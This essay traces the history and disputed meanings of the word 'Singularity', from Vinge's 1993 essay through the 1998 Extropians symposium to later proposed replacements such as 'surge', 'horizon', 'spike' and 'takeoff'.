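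Vinge also gave a reason to expect the change to be fast. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each change in the world. People can ask "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds that could run such simulations much faster would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

Vinge's essay gives two accounts of what is essential to the Singularity. When Vinge distinguishes his idea from von Neumann's, he writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Later, when he imagines a future in which the Singularity never happens, he identifies the essence as the "intellectual runaway". A mind far beyond any human one that never improved itself or designed another would be superhuman, but there would be no runaway. Vinge evidently expected the two to arrive together,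 but readers could find support in the essay for either meaning of the word.

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in some way besides speed. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. He thought most speculation was about the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the Singularity. The example of the halving intervals, in which computing speed reaches infinity after four years, involves only weak superhumanity.

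### A corner in a curve and the center of a black hole

Vinge explained most directly in 2005 why he chose the word "Singularity". In his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he gave an audience of computing professionals one analogy from mathematics and another from physics. He revised this list of analogies five months later for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*.

According to the September version, a singularity in mathematics is "a place where some regularity property is lost". Regularity here means some kind of smoothness. For example, the function |x|, which turns negative numbers into positive ones, has a sharp corner at zero, so it has no slope there, although its value is 0. Vinge noted in both talks that nothing has to become infinite at a singularity.

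A corner of this kind is enough to make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year until a certain day and by 30% a year from then on. Output does not jump on that day, and it never becomes infinite. But someone who extended the old curve for ten years from that day would predict a 34% rise, when output would actually grow to almost fourteen times its starting level.

Vinge's 1993 essay similarly compares the approaching Singularity to the shock in a compressible flow. A shock wave, such as the one around a supersonic aircraft, is a thin front where pressure and density change abruptly but remain finite on both sides.

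In the physics analogy, a singularity is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Vinge's example in 1983 was the center of a black hole, where Einstein's equations give infinite curvature and stop applying. His metaphor kept the breakdown of the rules but not the infinity. Stewart Brand's *The Singularity* (1999) traced the metaphor to black hole physics and quoted Stephen Hawking, who wrote that the laws of science and people's ability to predict the future would break down at a singularity.

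The two analogies support different claims. In the economic example, people could measure the new growth rate after a year or two and start forecasting again, so a loss of regularity does not make the future unknowable for long. Vinge needed the physics analogy to claim that the future would stay unknowable, and he needed a stronger form of it than physicists do. Physicists hope to find a theory that describes the center of a black hole, and if they succeed, other people will be able to learn it. The character in *Marooned in Realtime* thinks that the new models are beyond human intelligence, so nobody could learn them without becoming more intelligent.

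Vinge later weakened this claim. In 1983 he called the transition "impenetrable", and in a 1995 interview with Wired he said he called it a singularity because things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". By 2005, after defending the word in a 1998 debate, he described what came afterwards as only "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". The milder wording fits his 1993 essay better, since he speculated quite freely there about a later world in which minds would exchange thoughts at enormous bandwidths and copy and merge parts of themselves.

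The list in each talk ends with a third explanation of the name, "The apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism", to which Vinge added a smiley in September. The joke is fairly accurate, because Vinge predicted the end of the human era by assuming that technology would keep improving. He told the same audience that the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic scenario, though he added that it could also be catastrophic. Less friendly readers also compared the Singularity to the apocalypse. Walton borrowed the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" from a character in a Ken MacLeod novel.

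### The population curve and the meanings that ran together

Vinge's references for his September talk included a paper by Johansen and Sornette on a "finite-time singularity" in world population and economic growth. He remarked that it arrived at the prospect of a strange near future "from a very different direction". Such papers use "singularity" in its strict mathematical sense.

The best-known curve of this kind is the one that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted to human population in 1960. Most animals compete when they become crowded, so their numbers grow more slowly. People can communicate and cooperate, and von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a larger population might therefore be better at keeping its members alive. They let the growth rate per person rise with the number of people, and obtained

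N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. The formula gives 2.7 billion people for 1958, 6.9 billion for 2000, 27 billion for 2020 and an infinite number in November 2026. Since the exponent is almost 1, each doubling takes about half of the time that is left.

The fit left the date uncertain by five and a half years either way, and according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, von Foerster apparently chose 13 November because it was his birthday. The press took him at his word. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced him as the latest person to announce the extinction of the human race, and remarked that he relied on scholarly equations rather than mystical revelation. The physicist Victor Yakovenko has since revisited the question with data up to 2023. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*,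 he finds that growth of this form began only around 1700, and his curve for that period reaches infinity in 2030.

The population curve has almost the same shape as the curve of the halving intervals, but it rises because more people cooperate better. Although it has a mathematical singularity, Vinge would not have called it the Singularity, because nobody in the model becomes more intelligent.

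In *What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians list that people had confused the two. His message of 30 July repeated a letter that Dr. Dobb's Journal, a magazine for programmers, had published in March 2000. Swaine, a writer for the magazine, had defined the Singularity by rapid change, steep graphs of processing power and the resulting inability to predict the future. Yudkowsky replied that this was not the historical meaning, and that the word had traveled in a circle.

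By Yudkowsky's account, "singularity" first described a mathematical function going to infinity, and then the center of a black hole, where gravity becomes infinite. Vinge borrowed the black hole term to describe how hard it is to understand a future that contains greater minds. Other people then tried to calculate the date. Some extended Moore's law until it met an estimate of the brain's processing power, which gave 2035. Others graphed different things, such as the year when human lifespan would start to rise by more than a year per year. Some, "including myself", speculated half-seriously that intelligence would go to infinity once intelligent machines did the research. These two habits combined, and people could then call any graph of the future that reached infinity the Singularity. One was the graph of population, which Yudkowsky wrote would reach infinity in 2029 and had "nothing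 to do with intelligence enhancement".

Yudkowsky named nobody who had made the mistake, and much of the story is his own recollection. Some of it is confirmed by Brand, who reported in 1999 that some enthusiasts agreed on 2035, give or take a few years, for what they called the "techno-rapture". But the meaning Yudkowsky objected to was older than he implied. Marc Stiegler, in a 1989 story quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, described the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that people are overwhelmed trying to keep up. His description did not mention superhuman minds, although he credited Vinge with the idea. Vinge's own work lent itself to this reading, through the exponential curves in his novel and later the runaway in his essay.

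The letter did not settle the matter. *What is the Singularity?* (Smart, 2001), published five months before Yudkowsky's message, defined the term as the time when technological change becomes effectively instantaneous from the point of view of present-day humans. Smart disagreed with the proposal that they would be unable to comprehend what followed. He thus kept the idea of acceleration but rejected Vinge's reason for using the word. In 2000 Yudkowsky had insisted on what the word "really means", but by 2007 he was sorting talk of the Singularity into three schools for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

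The mixture of meanings also affected the objections to the term. In February 2010 Robin Hamilton asked the American Dialect Society's email list whether Vinge's term could be extended to describe the scattered state of British and American poetry. Another member, Victor Steinbok, suspected that the idea came from Vinge's failure to understand "exponential" in Moore's law. After Hamilton told him that Vinge was a professional mathematician, Steinbok (2010), in *Singularity*, apologized but suggested that the misinterpretation might be deliberate. He thought dictionaries could reasonably leave the new sense out. His complaint would be fair against someone who claimed that exponential growth alone leads to a singularity, but it does not address Vinge's claim that people cannot foresee what greater minds will do.

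In the same year Chalmers reported that Good's intelligence explosion was "now often known as the 'singularity'". He distinguished a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He chose a moderate sense, which he called perhaps the core of the term, in which an explosion occurs through Good's mechanism. This sense requires neither infinite growth nor unpredictability. His choice gave philosophers a definite argument to examine, but it left the word with little connection to the two analogies Vinge had offered for it.

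Chalmers placed the singularity later than Vinge did. In the abstract of his May 2010 Oxford lecture, he described it as the rapid transition from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence, by which he meant AI about as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Vinge's Singularity begins with the first greater-than-human intelligence and does not have to involve AI. If biologists produced a few people much more intelligent than anyone before them, and those people never built an intelligent machine, Vinge could say that the Singularity had come, but by Chalmers's definition it would not have started.

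## The 1998 dispute over "horizon", and Max More's "surge"

In 1998 Robin Hanson asked for criticism of Vinge's version of the Singularity only, because he thought conversations on the subject ranged too widely to examine any part of it closely. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, told the Extropians list on 17 August that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each, and that 13 had done so. Vinge replied to all 13, and the list held an open discussion for two weeks in September. According to the list of names in Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, those who did not comment included I. J. Good and Gunther Stent, whose prediction of an end to progress Vinge had cited.

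### Bostrom's three meanings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, commented in *Singularity and Predictability* (1998) that "Singularity" could mean at least three things. "Verticality" is a point when technology develops extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman AI. "Unpredictability" is a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

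Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true but the future stayed predictable, one could say either that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling to avoid misunderstandings.

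Sandberg later credited Bostrom with first noting the three main groups of meanings: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. Only the prediction horizon closely matches one of Bostrom's own meanings. Verticality is a moment of extreme speed, while accelerating change can be a trend that lasts for centuries. Bostrom's second meaning doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

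Bostrom wanted to keep Unpredictability out of the definition because he thought it created "a mental block". It implies that nobody can learn anything about the world after the singularity, so nobody has a reason to try to make the singularity go well. He thought people could predict a few things. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. People might also be able to work out its values, since they or their descendants would create it. Knowing its values would help them predict what the world would be like, because a being with very advanced technology could make the world conform to whatever it valued.

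He distinguished this kind of prediction from imagining what the future would be like. If a superintelligence set out to maximize pleasure, people might predict that it would succeed without being able to imagine how the pleasures would feel. Vinge's comparisons with dogs and goldfish are mostly about understanding, so they don't show that prediction is impossible. Hal Finney made a similar point during the discussion, using the example of butterflies, which avoid large animals, including people. Butterflies don't understand people at all, but their simple model of human behavior is useful because some people do try to catch them.

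Vinge answered that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. As in his 1993 essay, he reasoned that faster simulation makes for faster progress. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He had kept Bostrom's second meaning and a mild version of the third. By this definition, a change that took a century could still be a singularity, even though Vinge had earlier spoken of a "runaway".

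Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and thought the dispute was now about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AIs might transform the world beyond recognition over a billion years. Vinge expected the AIs within decades and the transformation a few years later. Hanson did not think faster simulation supported this timing. He argued that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until a century ago, although brains ran no faster. Computer processors had since become much faster without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might make little difference until they passed some threshold.

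On 16 September, after Vinge had repeated his two claims to the list, Hanson gave up and wrote "O.K. Uncle". To Hanson, Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and Vinge's opinions about speed were not part of the concept. Hanson was disappointed because he had wanted a forecast he could test. But a name doesn't have to contain a forecast, just as people can define "earthquake" without saying when the next one will come.

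### Horizons, fog and Yudkowsky's two stages

Bostrom had suggested "horizon" a year before the symposium. Dan Clemmensen, another member of the list, had defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. In *Re: Black Goo* (1997), Bostrom replied that this definition made the Singularity depend on who was looking, and when. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction, the Singularity would not occur for him, even if progress accelerated immensely. He preferred to call the event "singularity" and the limit of prediction "the horizon". He also hoped the new name would be less likely to give people an excuse to close their minds. Eric Drexler, who had popularized nanotechnology, had recently warned a conference about that risk.

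Bostrom wanted to divide the meanings between two words, but others wanted to replace "singularity". Alexander Chislenko wrote in his comment for Hanson that he preferred "Concept Horizon", because it implied an observer, many possible points of entry and a position nobody could pin down. In October 1997 Ramez Naam had objected that even a horizon was too sharp. He suggested an "event fog", in which prediction gets harder the further ahead people look. Yudkowsky answered that after a few cycles of self-enhancement a superintelligence would be trillions of light-years into the fog, so it hardly mattered how gradually the fog thickened. That answer works only if the cycles are short. If each took twenty years, people would spend decades in thin fog, where they could still make some predictions.

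In Hanson's symposium, Peter McCluskey suggested replacing "singularity" with "the transcendence" or "the transcension", because he thought the mathematical connotations of "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a sudden jump. Vinge agreed that the greatest weakness of his term was probably that it implied something going infinite. He liked "the transcendence" but noted that people sometimes associated the word with religion.

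Yudkowsky tried to clear up the terminology in a message of 14 September, *Singularity: Horizon* (Yudkowsky, 1998). Damien Sullivan had argued on the list that superintelligences already existed, because companies could make things, such as a Boeing 747, that no single person fully understood. Yudkowsky's solution was to split the Singularity in two, using the double colon that programmers use to mark a part of something larger. "Singularity::Horizon" covered advances in the speed of progress, and "Singularity::Transcension" was the total remaking of the world by superintelligences.

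Yudkowsky divided the Horizon into "Speed Phases", each with a typical doubling time. The doubling time was eons for hunter-gatherers, millennia after agriculture, centuries after the printing press and a few decades in the industrial phase, where he placed the present. It would fall to years or months once the internet could instantly find each person the information they most wanted to read. Each phase counted as Horizon when seen from an earlier one. He also classed corporations as Horizon, because he wanted to keep "superintelligence" for something much greater than human.

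This settled Sullivan's question by definition, but it did not clear up the terminology. Yudkowsky called his second stage both "Transcension" and "Transcendence" in the same message. By "Horizon" he meant a stage of history, whereas Bostrom meant the limit of what somebody could foresee. In Yudkowsky's earlier comment for the symposium, the Horizon began with the first transhuman and might last a generation, but he now included changes as old as the printing press.

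The message also shows how easily people confused speed with greater intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that, from a present-day viewpoint, instantaneous speed was probably the most fundamental characteristic of the Transcendence. A superintelligence no smarter than a corporation but a thousand times as fast would make a year's progress about every nine hours. Less than two years later, he told readers of Dr. Dobb's Journal that "Singularity" did not mean rapid change.

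### Vinge's reasons for keeping his word

On 16 September, Michael Lorrey described the singularity as a moving horizon, set by how far anyone could see into the future, rather than a destination. As people became more intelligent they would see further, and would still think of themselves as human. "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future. It will NEVER be reached", he wrote. Another member, den Otter, thought it more useful to say that the singularity began when superintelligence emerged, which would make it a real event with a fixed date, perhaps thirty years away.

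Three days after Lorrey's message, Hanson forwarded a message from Vinge (1998), *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*. It doesn't mention whom Vinge was answering, though Lorrey's view is close to the one Vinge discusses. Vinge began by agreeing that a person who became greater than human "would regard the singularity more properly as a horizon", then explained why he still preferred "singularity".

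His first reason was the size of the change, which he thought would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. "Horizon" reminded him of past technological horizons, which people had adapted to because the human mind is flexible. He thought this change would be qualitatively greater, although augmented participants might cope with it easily.

Vinge was probably right about how the word sounds, since people talk cheerfully about new horizons. But "horizon" doesn't imply anything about the size of what lies beyond it, and neither does "singularity", which in mathematics can be just a corner in a curve. Hanson had also disputed the comparison with goldfish, arguing that they fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People are capable of it, so somebody could explain a very different mind to them. If so, a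 mind could be far better than a human one without being as incomprehensible to us as people are to goldfish. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition.

His second reason was that a horizon assumes "persistence of identity", meaning that someone travels toward it and remains the same person along the way. Vinge compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. One could argue that the embryo has simply been enhanced, and the child certainly "encompasses" it, but the change is so large that "horizon" didn't seem like the right metaphor to him.

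The embryo is not a very good example for Vinge's purpose. It develops over months, with no point where the old description suddenly fails, so "singularity" doesn't suit it either. Many people would also say that the child is the same organism as the embryo, in which case identity does persist.

His better example came from distributed systems, which engineers were designing with many "labile" (quick to change) processes running on different machines. Vinge imagined processes like these with the mental power of a human or more, and expected "weird things" to happen to the notion of a self. If a mind makes a thousand copies of itself in the morning and merges six hundred of them in the evening, it is not obvious whose horizon has receded. Vinge found it hard to see such a process as one of "us" just moving along to better things.

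This argument is a real difficulty for Lorrey's horizon, which moves because the observer improves. It isn't one for Bostrom's, which is a limit on what someone can predict now and exists even if that person never goes anywhere or doesn't survive the change. The argument also doesn't favor "singularity", since neither the corner in a curve nor the center of a black hole has anything to do with identity. Vinge also acknowledged that "horizon" has the merit of implying that change is ongoing.

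Part of the trouble was that "horizon" has two familiar meanings. The horizon at sea recedes as a ship sails toward it. Nothing that crosses the event horizon of a black hole can return, and people outside can't see past it. Someone falling through the event horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special, much as Vinge's augmented participants might accept the change calmly. Lorrey wrote "event horizon" but described one that recedes, and Vinge's objection about identity fits the receding kind best.

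The suggestion still comes up, as in Wheatley's *Not a Singularity but an Event Horizon* (2022). He dislikes "singularity" because a mathematical singularity in physics usually means that the physics is missing something. He prefers an event horizon for AI that is "always ahead, yet getting ever closer". He suggests that even someone who reads all the public news about AI until bedtime might one day wake up to a surprise. His horizon differs from the one at sea, which does not get closer, and from the one around a black hole, which a traveler can pass.

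The 1998 discussion did not change what most people called the process. When the magazine Extropy Online published the discussion that November, *ANNOUNCE* (Chislenko, 1998) described the Singularity as highly controversial, with arguments ranging from its definition to its possible consequences.

### A surge instead of a singularity

Max More ended his comment for the symposium with a different name: "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow or that, if it did, it would change everything within weeks.

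More argued against a quick jump to superintelligence. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists had not made anyone much smarter, and he saw no reason why AIs should do better. A single AI might think much faster than a single person, he argued, but people can divide research among a community. This argument underestimates what speed and copying might do, since AIs could also form communities, and larger ones. More did accept that millions of very fast minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", but not a radical discontinuity.

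More's argument about the wider world was stronger. A superintelligence would need money, the cooperation of slower people and organizations, and time to run experiments and build things. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone saw much effect on productivity, because they first had to reorganize their work. He therefore expected progress to accelerate without a sharp break, even if superintelligence appeared suddenly. Vinge still thought the transition would be extremely fast, but wrote that a slow one would be much safer and that he hoped for it.

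More had earlier presented "surge" as an alternative to the Singularity. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), a dialogue published on Kurzweil's website on 26 February, he treated it as one of three meanings of the word "Singularity".

In the first meaning, the Singularity is a "wall" or prediction horizon, beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future. Max More noted that some people put it at a fixed date, often around 2035, while others think it keeps moving to later dates, even though people can see fewer years ahead as progress accelerates.

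A fixed wall and a moving horizon can exist together. In the example of the halving intervals, computing speed reaches infinity after four years. Suppose forecasters can always see one doubling ahead. At the start they can see to year 2, at year 2 they can see to year 3, and at year 3 they can see to year 3.5. Their horizon keeps moving, as Lorrey thought it would, but never passes year 4. With ordinary exponential growth, doubling every two years, they would always see two years ahead and never reach a wall.

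More's second meaning was the "AI-Singularity", which he associated with Hans Moravec. In this scenario, superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI and leaves people behind in "a runaway acceleration", unless the machines are kind enough to raise people to their level by copying human minds into computers.

The third was the surge, which More expected. Technology would transform the human condition rapidly but not discontinuously, and the rate of change would not have to approach infinity. People might become posthuman in stages, some sooner than others. He thought it fairly likely, for instance, that they would achieve very long lives before superintelligence. His best guess was that the surge would come around the middle of the twenty-first century, and he would be surprised if it had not come by the century's end.

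More thought that people could still call this a singularity, because it would be very brief by historical standards and today's humans would probably find the result largely incomprehensible. Both reasons are weak. The industrial revolution was also brief by that standard. And if incomprehensibility is enough, this meaning of "singularity" again depends on the wall, which it was supposed to do without. His 1998 sentence was clearer, because anyone who heard "surge, not singularity" would know that he was denying a sudden break.

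Kurzweil readily accepted "surge", replying that the trends he had studied implied "at least" this form of Singularity in the first half of the century. He thought a wall would require infinite change, while a surge was compatible with exponential growth, which looks infinite only to someone who can't keep up. He expected people to enhance themselves with technology, so someone would always be able to understand the changes, though perhaps only a superintelligence.

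Vinge's wall required only minds that people could not follow, not infinite change, so Kurzweil had not ruled it out. Kurzweil also wrote that exponential growth becomes explosive after "the knee of the curve". But an exponential curve has no knee, and where one seems to appear depends on where the graph ends. If something doubles every year, a graph of ten years looks almost flat until about year 7, and a graph of twenty years looks almost flat until about year 17. "Surge" can cause the same mistake by suggesting that growth suddenly speeds up, when a steady exponential grows at the same percentage rate throughout.

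### The Future Rapture

More ended one of his answers in the dialogue by warning that many people attach themselves without rational thought to beliefs that promise salvation. The Christian rapture, in which God suddenly takes the saved to a better place, is an example. More feared that the Singularity was especially prone to "being hijacked" by such hopes, and that otherwise rational people, whom he called "Passive Singularitarians", would use it as a reason to stop taking responsibility for the future. He already saw people who hoped to live for a very long time but apparently didn't exercise or eat well, because they expected medicine to cure aging before they died.

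More thought people were more likely to become passive if they believed that the Singularity would come at a specific time, and even more likely if they thought it the inevitable result of other people's work. He did not think the concept itself made them passive. He also blamed some of Vinge's language. Vinge had written that the change would do away with all the old rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and More thought this came dangerously close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture".

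Others had made similar complaints in 1998. Damien Broderick, a science fiction writer, quoted Sandberg's remark that many discussions ended with the claim that nobody could predict anything after the singularity. Sandberg compared the people who say this to believers who say "It is the Will of God" and ask nothing more. A change of name might help with his worry that people stop thinking, since "fog" or "surge" doesn't suggest that prediction is impossible. It would do less for More's worry that people stop acting, because they can wait passively for a surge too.

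Kurzweil replied that the longing for salvation was not necessarily irrational. "Perhaps we have this inclination precisely to anticipate the Singularity", he wrote, and perhaps irrational belief systems had hijacked the Singularity rather than the other way around. He did not explain how people could have acquired the inclination for that purpose. Natural selection can't prepare a species for an event that hasn't happened yet, and a longing thousands of years old isn't evidence about computers.

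Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity and warned that technology might go badly wrong. But he also wrote that halting progress was "essentially impossible", and compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river, which flows around them. More had said that he did not think the Singularity inevitable, and that belief in inevitability was one of the things that made passivity more likely. Kurzweil's argument that progress could not be halted did not address this concern.

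More returned to the subject in a 2025 series of essays. The archive of his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, dates the first, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", to 22 June and the second, "The Non-Singular Singularity", to 24 August. "The Non-Singular Singularity" separates several meanings of the word. It asks, in a sentence quoted by one reader, whether people can "maintain AC but avoid IE and a PH", apparently meaning accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. In 2002 More had asked which of the meanings would come true, and now he also asked which of them people should want. By a prediction horizon he presumably meant a wall, since no one can avoid a moving horizon: there has always been some limit to how far ahead people can see.

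Another reader doubted that change was accelerating at all, because American productivity had grown by 110% between 1950 and 1985 (about 2.1% a year) but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020 (about 1.7% a year). A reply that seems to be More's agrees that recent decades do little to support a singularity as "a smooth exponential", but points out that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend instead. The productivity figures are evidence against a surge that has already begun, but they don't rule out a later one.

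## The search for a better word, 2004 onwards: Spike, phase change, revolution

In September 2004 Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who had published one of Vinge's novels in electronic form, asked his blog's readers to help him replace the word "Singularity". *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004) described Vinge's idea as a change so deep that people living before it cannot understand it. Templeton thought such an important concept needed a good name, and wrote that the existing one was wrong for readers who know the mathematics and "meaningless to those who don't".

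Templeton's standard example of a singularity was 1/x, which is undefined at zero and heads toward infinity nearby. (He wrote that it rises exponentially, but it rises hyperbolically, like the population curve.) He expected no such point in history, and used the development of language as a comparison. No explanation could have helped an ancestor without language enjoy poetry, but language developed continuously, so nobody can name the second when it became fit for Shakespeare.

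Continuity alone is not quite enough to make the word wrong. Templeton himself counted sharp corners as singularities, and a curve with a corner is continuous, since one can draw it without lifting the pen. To reject the word, he needed the stronger claim that the change would also be smooth.

His point about everyone else is harder to answer, because most people have never heard of a singularity in mathematics or physics. He wanted a metaphor more like a blind corner, which a driver can't see around until reaching it. But a blind corner doesn't suggest acceleration, which he thought caused the blindness, and the best image he could find for that was flying off a cliff.

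### Replies to Templeton

Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, defended the word "Singularity". He thought Templeton was imagining a change slow enough for people to keep up with. If a machine rapidly improved itself, Atkins argued, people might later be able to point to a "period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". He added that Vinge had meant a specific event, the creation of the first greater-than-human intelligence, so Templeton was looking for a name for a "slow Singularity".

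These defenses are separate, because the creation of the first such mind would be a specific event even if little else happened for a century. The argument from speed makes the name depend on a forecast, so nobody could tell whether "Singularity" was the right word until the change was over. That argument also depends on the scale of the graph. Since 75.8 hours is less than a hundredth of one percent of a century, the change would look vertical on a graph of the whole century but like a slope on a graph of that week.

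Another reader, Brian Hurt, preferred "technological phase change". He doubted that progress could become infinite, because the speed of light and the limits of information storage would stop it. In his analogy, ice follows predictable rules until it melts, and then the water follows new ones that nobody could have extrapolated from the ice. Hurt pointed out that the change need not happen all at once, since part of a block can melt while the rest stays frozen.

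Melting does combine a slow process with a sharp difference between the states before and after it. A kilogram of ice at 0°C absorbs about 334 kilojoules as it melts, enough to heat the same amount of water from 0°C to 80°C, and its temperature does not change until it has all melted. But melting lacks the acceleration that Templeton had asked for, since ice doesn't melt faster just because some of it has already melted. Hurt's replacement for "singularity" is also still a singularity in the mild sense that Vinge gave the word a year later, because physicists define a phase change as a point where a quantity called the free energy stops varying smoothly. For melting ice, the graph of free energy has a corner at that point.

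A reader called Sam suggested "tipping point", a term he took from epidemiology. He meant the moment when something unknown spreads everywhere, perhaps within days, because of a small event that people identify only afterwards. This name does suggest feedback, since an outbreak spreads or dies out by the same arithmetic as the reaction in Turing's atomic pile. But fashions and influenza also have tipping points, and people can still understand the world after them.

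In January 2006 a reader named Steve offered "The Emergence", mainly because he thought that objecting to other people's ideas was too easy. He was content with "Singularity", arguing that people only needed a pronounceable label that nobody had taken, and he liked the capital letter and the "The". As an Esperantist, he knew how hard it is to change the words people use. Templeton disliked the capital letter because there had been a few singularities before and there might be more. Other readers suggested "defining moment" and "the point of anthesis", which is the opening of a flower. Yudkowsky jokingly proposed "International Talk Like a Pirate Day", then noted that the name was taken.

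### Spike, swell and the Takeoff

Damien Broderick also replied to Templeton. He considered "the Curtain" and "the Wall", found that neither conveyed acceleration, and asked, "How about... the Spike?" He was joking, since he had already written *The Spike*, which came out in Australia in 1997 and in a revised American edition in 2001, according to the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. He said in an interview, Locus' *Damien Broderick* (2005), that he coined the term just because "Singularity" seemed "kind of clunky", and that "Spike" was shorter, easier to picture and edgier.

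By May 1998 members of the Extropians list were using "spike" for an almost instantaneous change and "swell" for one that was merely fast by historical standards. In *Spike or Swell*, Broderick (1998) protested that he had meant "Spike" only as a "media-memorable" synonym for Vinge's term. He did not expect the change to happen overnight or even within a year, and he thought the Spike would recede as people approached it, like any horizon. Dan Clemmensen, who had been calling the instantaneous version a spike, apologized and said he should go back to calling it a "phase change". Hurt recommended that name six years later, partly because a phase change does not have to be instantaneous.

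Templeton returned to the subject in *Better word than "singularity"* (March 2008). He dismissed "the spike" as "just plain wrong" because a spike goes up and then comes sharply down, which would suit only a dystopian future. Broderick had not meant that, since he wrote in *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001) that people could not even reach the top of the curve and slide back to the base. But a few paragraphs earlier he had written that a Spike might "peak" in much less than a century, a word that usually implies a later decline.

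Templeton's own choice was "The Takeoff". Most people know the word, and he thought nobody would confuse its literal and metaphorical meanings. It suggests accelerating suddenly and leaving the ground for a new realm, and people in the field already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. He noticed that it can also mean something like a rip-off, but this didn't worry him much.

He worried more that it was too mild. In 2004 he had complained that "Singularity" wrongly implied a break in the path. Now he told readers that a name should suggest a discontinuity, at least in people's understanding. He rather liked "The Upheave", except that it made him think of vomiting. When a reader proposed "paradigm shift", he answered that it was far too bland and marketers had already taken it over to mean "A minor new release of our product."

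Templeton's "takeoff" was a good name for the acceleration, but besides being too mild, it did not convey the incomprehensibility he had set out to name, since passengers on a plane usually know where they are going. He explained to another reader that a singularity is a point people could not see beyond even if somebody fully explained what was there. A hunter-gatherer from Java could get an education and live in a modern society, but *Homo erectus* could not.

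### Kelly's phantom and Kurzweil's reply

By then Kurzweil had made "Singularity" much better known with *The Singularity Is Near*, published in September 2005. According to Fortune (2026), the book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and something like a merger of people and computers around 2045. Templeton, whose partner had contributed to the book, had advised Kurzweil against using the term.

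Kevin Kelly, an editor at the magazine Wired, replied to the book a few months later in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He called the Singularity a phantom that appears whenever people look back along an exponential curve. The steep part, like Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", moves whenever somebody extends the graph. In that sense the Singularity is always near, and Kelly concluded that it was "meaningless".

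He also criticized a chart of Kurzweil's that shows major events in biological and technological history. One axis gives the number of years before the present and the other the number of years until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events fall close to a straight line. Suppose events happened 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, so that each gap is half of the time then remaining before the present. If the pattern continues, the next events happened 50, 25 and 12.5 years ago, with infinitely many before today. This is hyperbolic growth with a true mathematical singularity, but the singularity always falls on the day the chart is drawn. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's line and found that the Singularity was now. Kelly thought Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a chart in 1800 and found that the Singularity was happening then.

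Franklin would have needed a different list, with events closer and closer together toward his own time. People may well produce such lists without meaning to, because they remember recent events best. If so, some of the acceleration in the chart comes from how people chose the events.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension invalid. He wrote that a straight line on a logarithmic chart can support a prediction only if the time axis is linear, and that he had meant this chart to show only that the pace had quickened. He conceded that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the Singularity is not a discrete event. He wrote that the metaphor referred to the event horizon around a black hole, past which it is difficult but not impossible to see, rather than to infinity.

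Kurzweil's best argument was about the effects of growth. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later it doubled from 10 million to 20 million, and the consequences were far greater, although the curve looked identical. This answers the objection that nothing special can happen on an exponential curve, because what makes a moment special may be the technology's effect on people's lives. The argument is a weaker defense of the word "singularity", since people understood the internet well enough as it spread and nobody called its arrival a singularity.

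### Tyler and "revolution"

In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tim Tyler argued, like Kelly, that an exponential curve has no singular point. He said that Kelly had later echoed some of his views. This point does not address Vinge's claim about greater minds, which Tyler answered separately. He argued that prediction does not break down on a particular date, because small uncertainties grow into large ones in any forecast, and some things become unpredictable after a few seconds while others stay predictable for billions of years.

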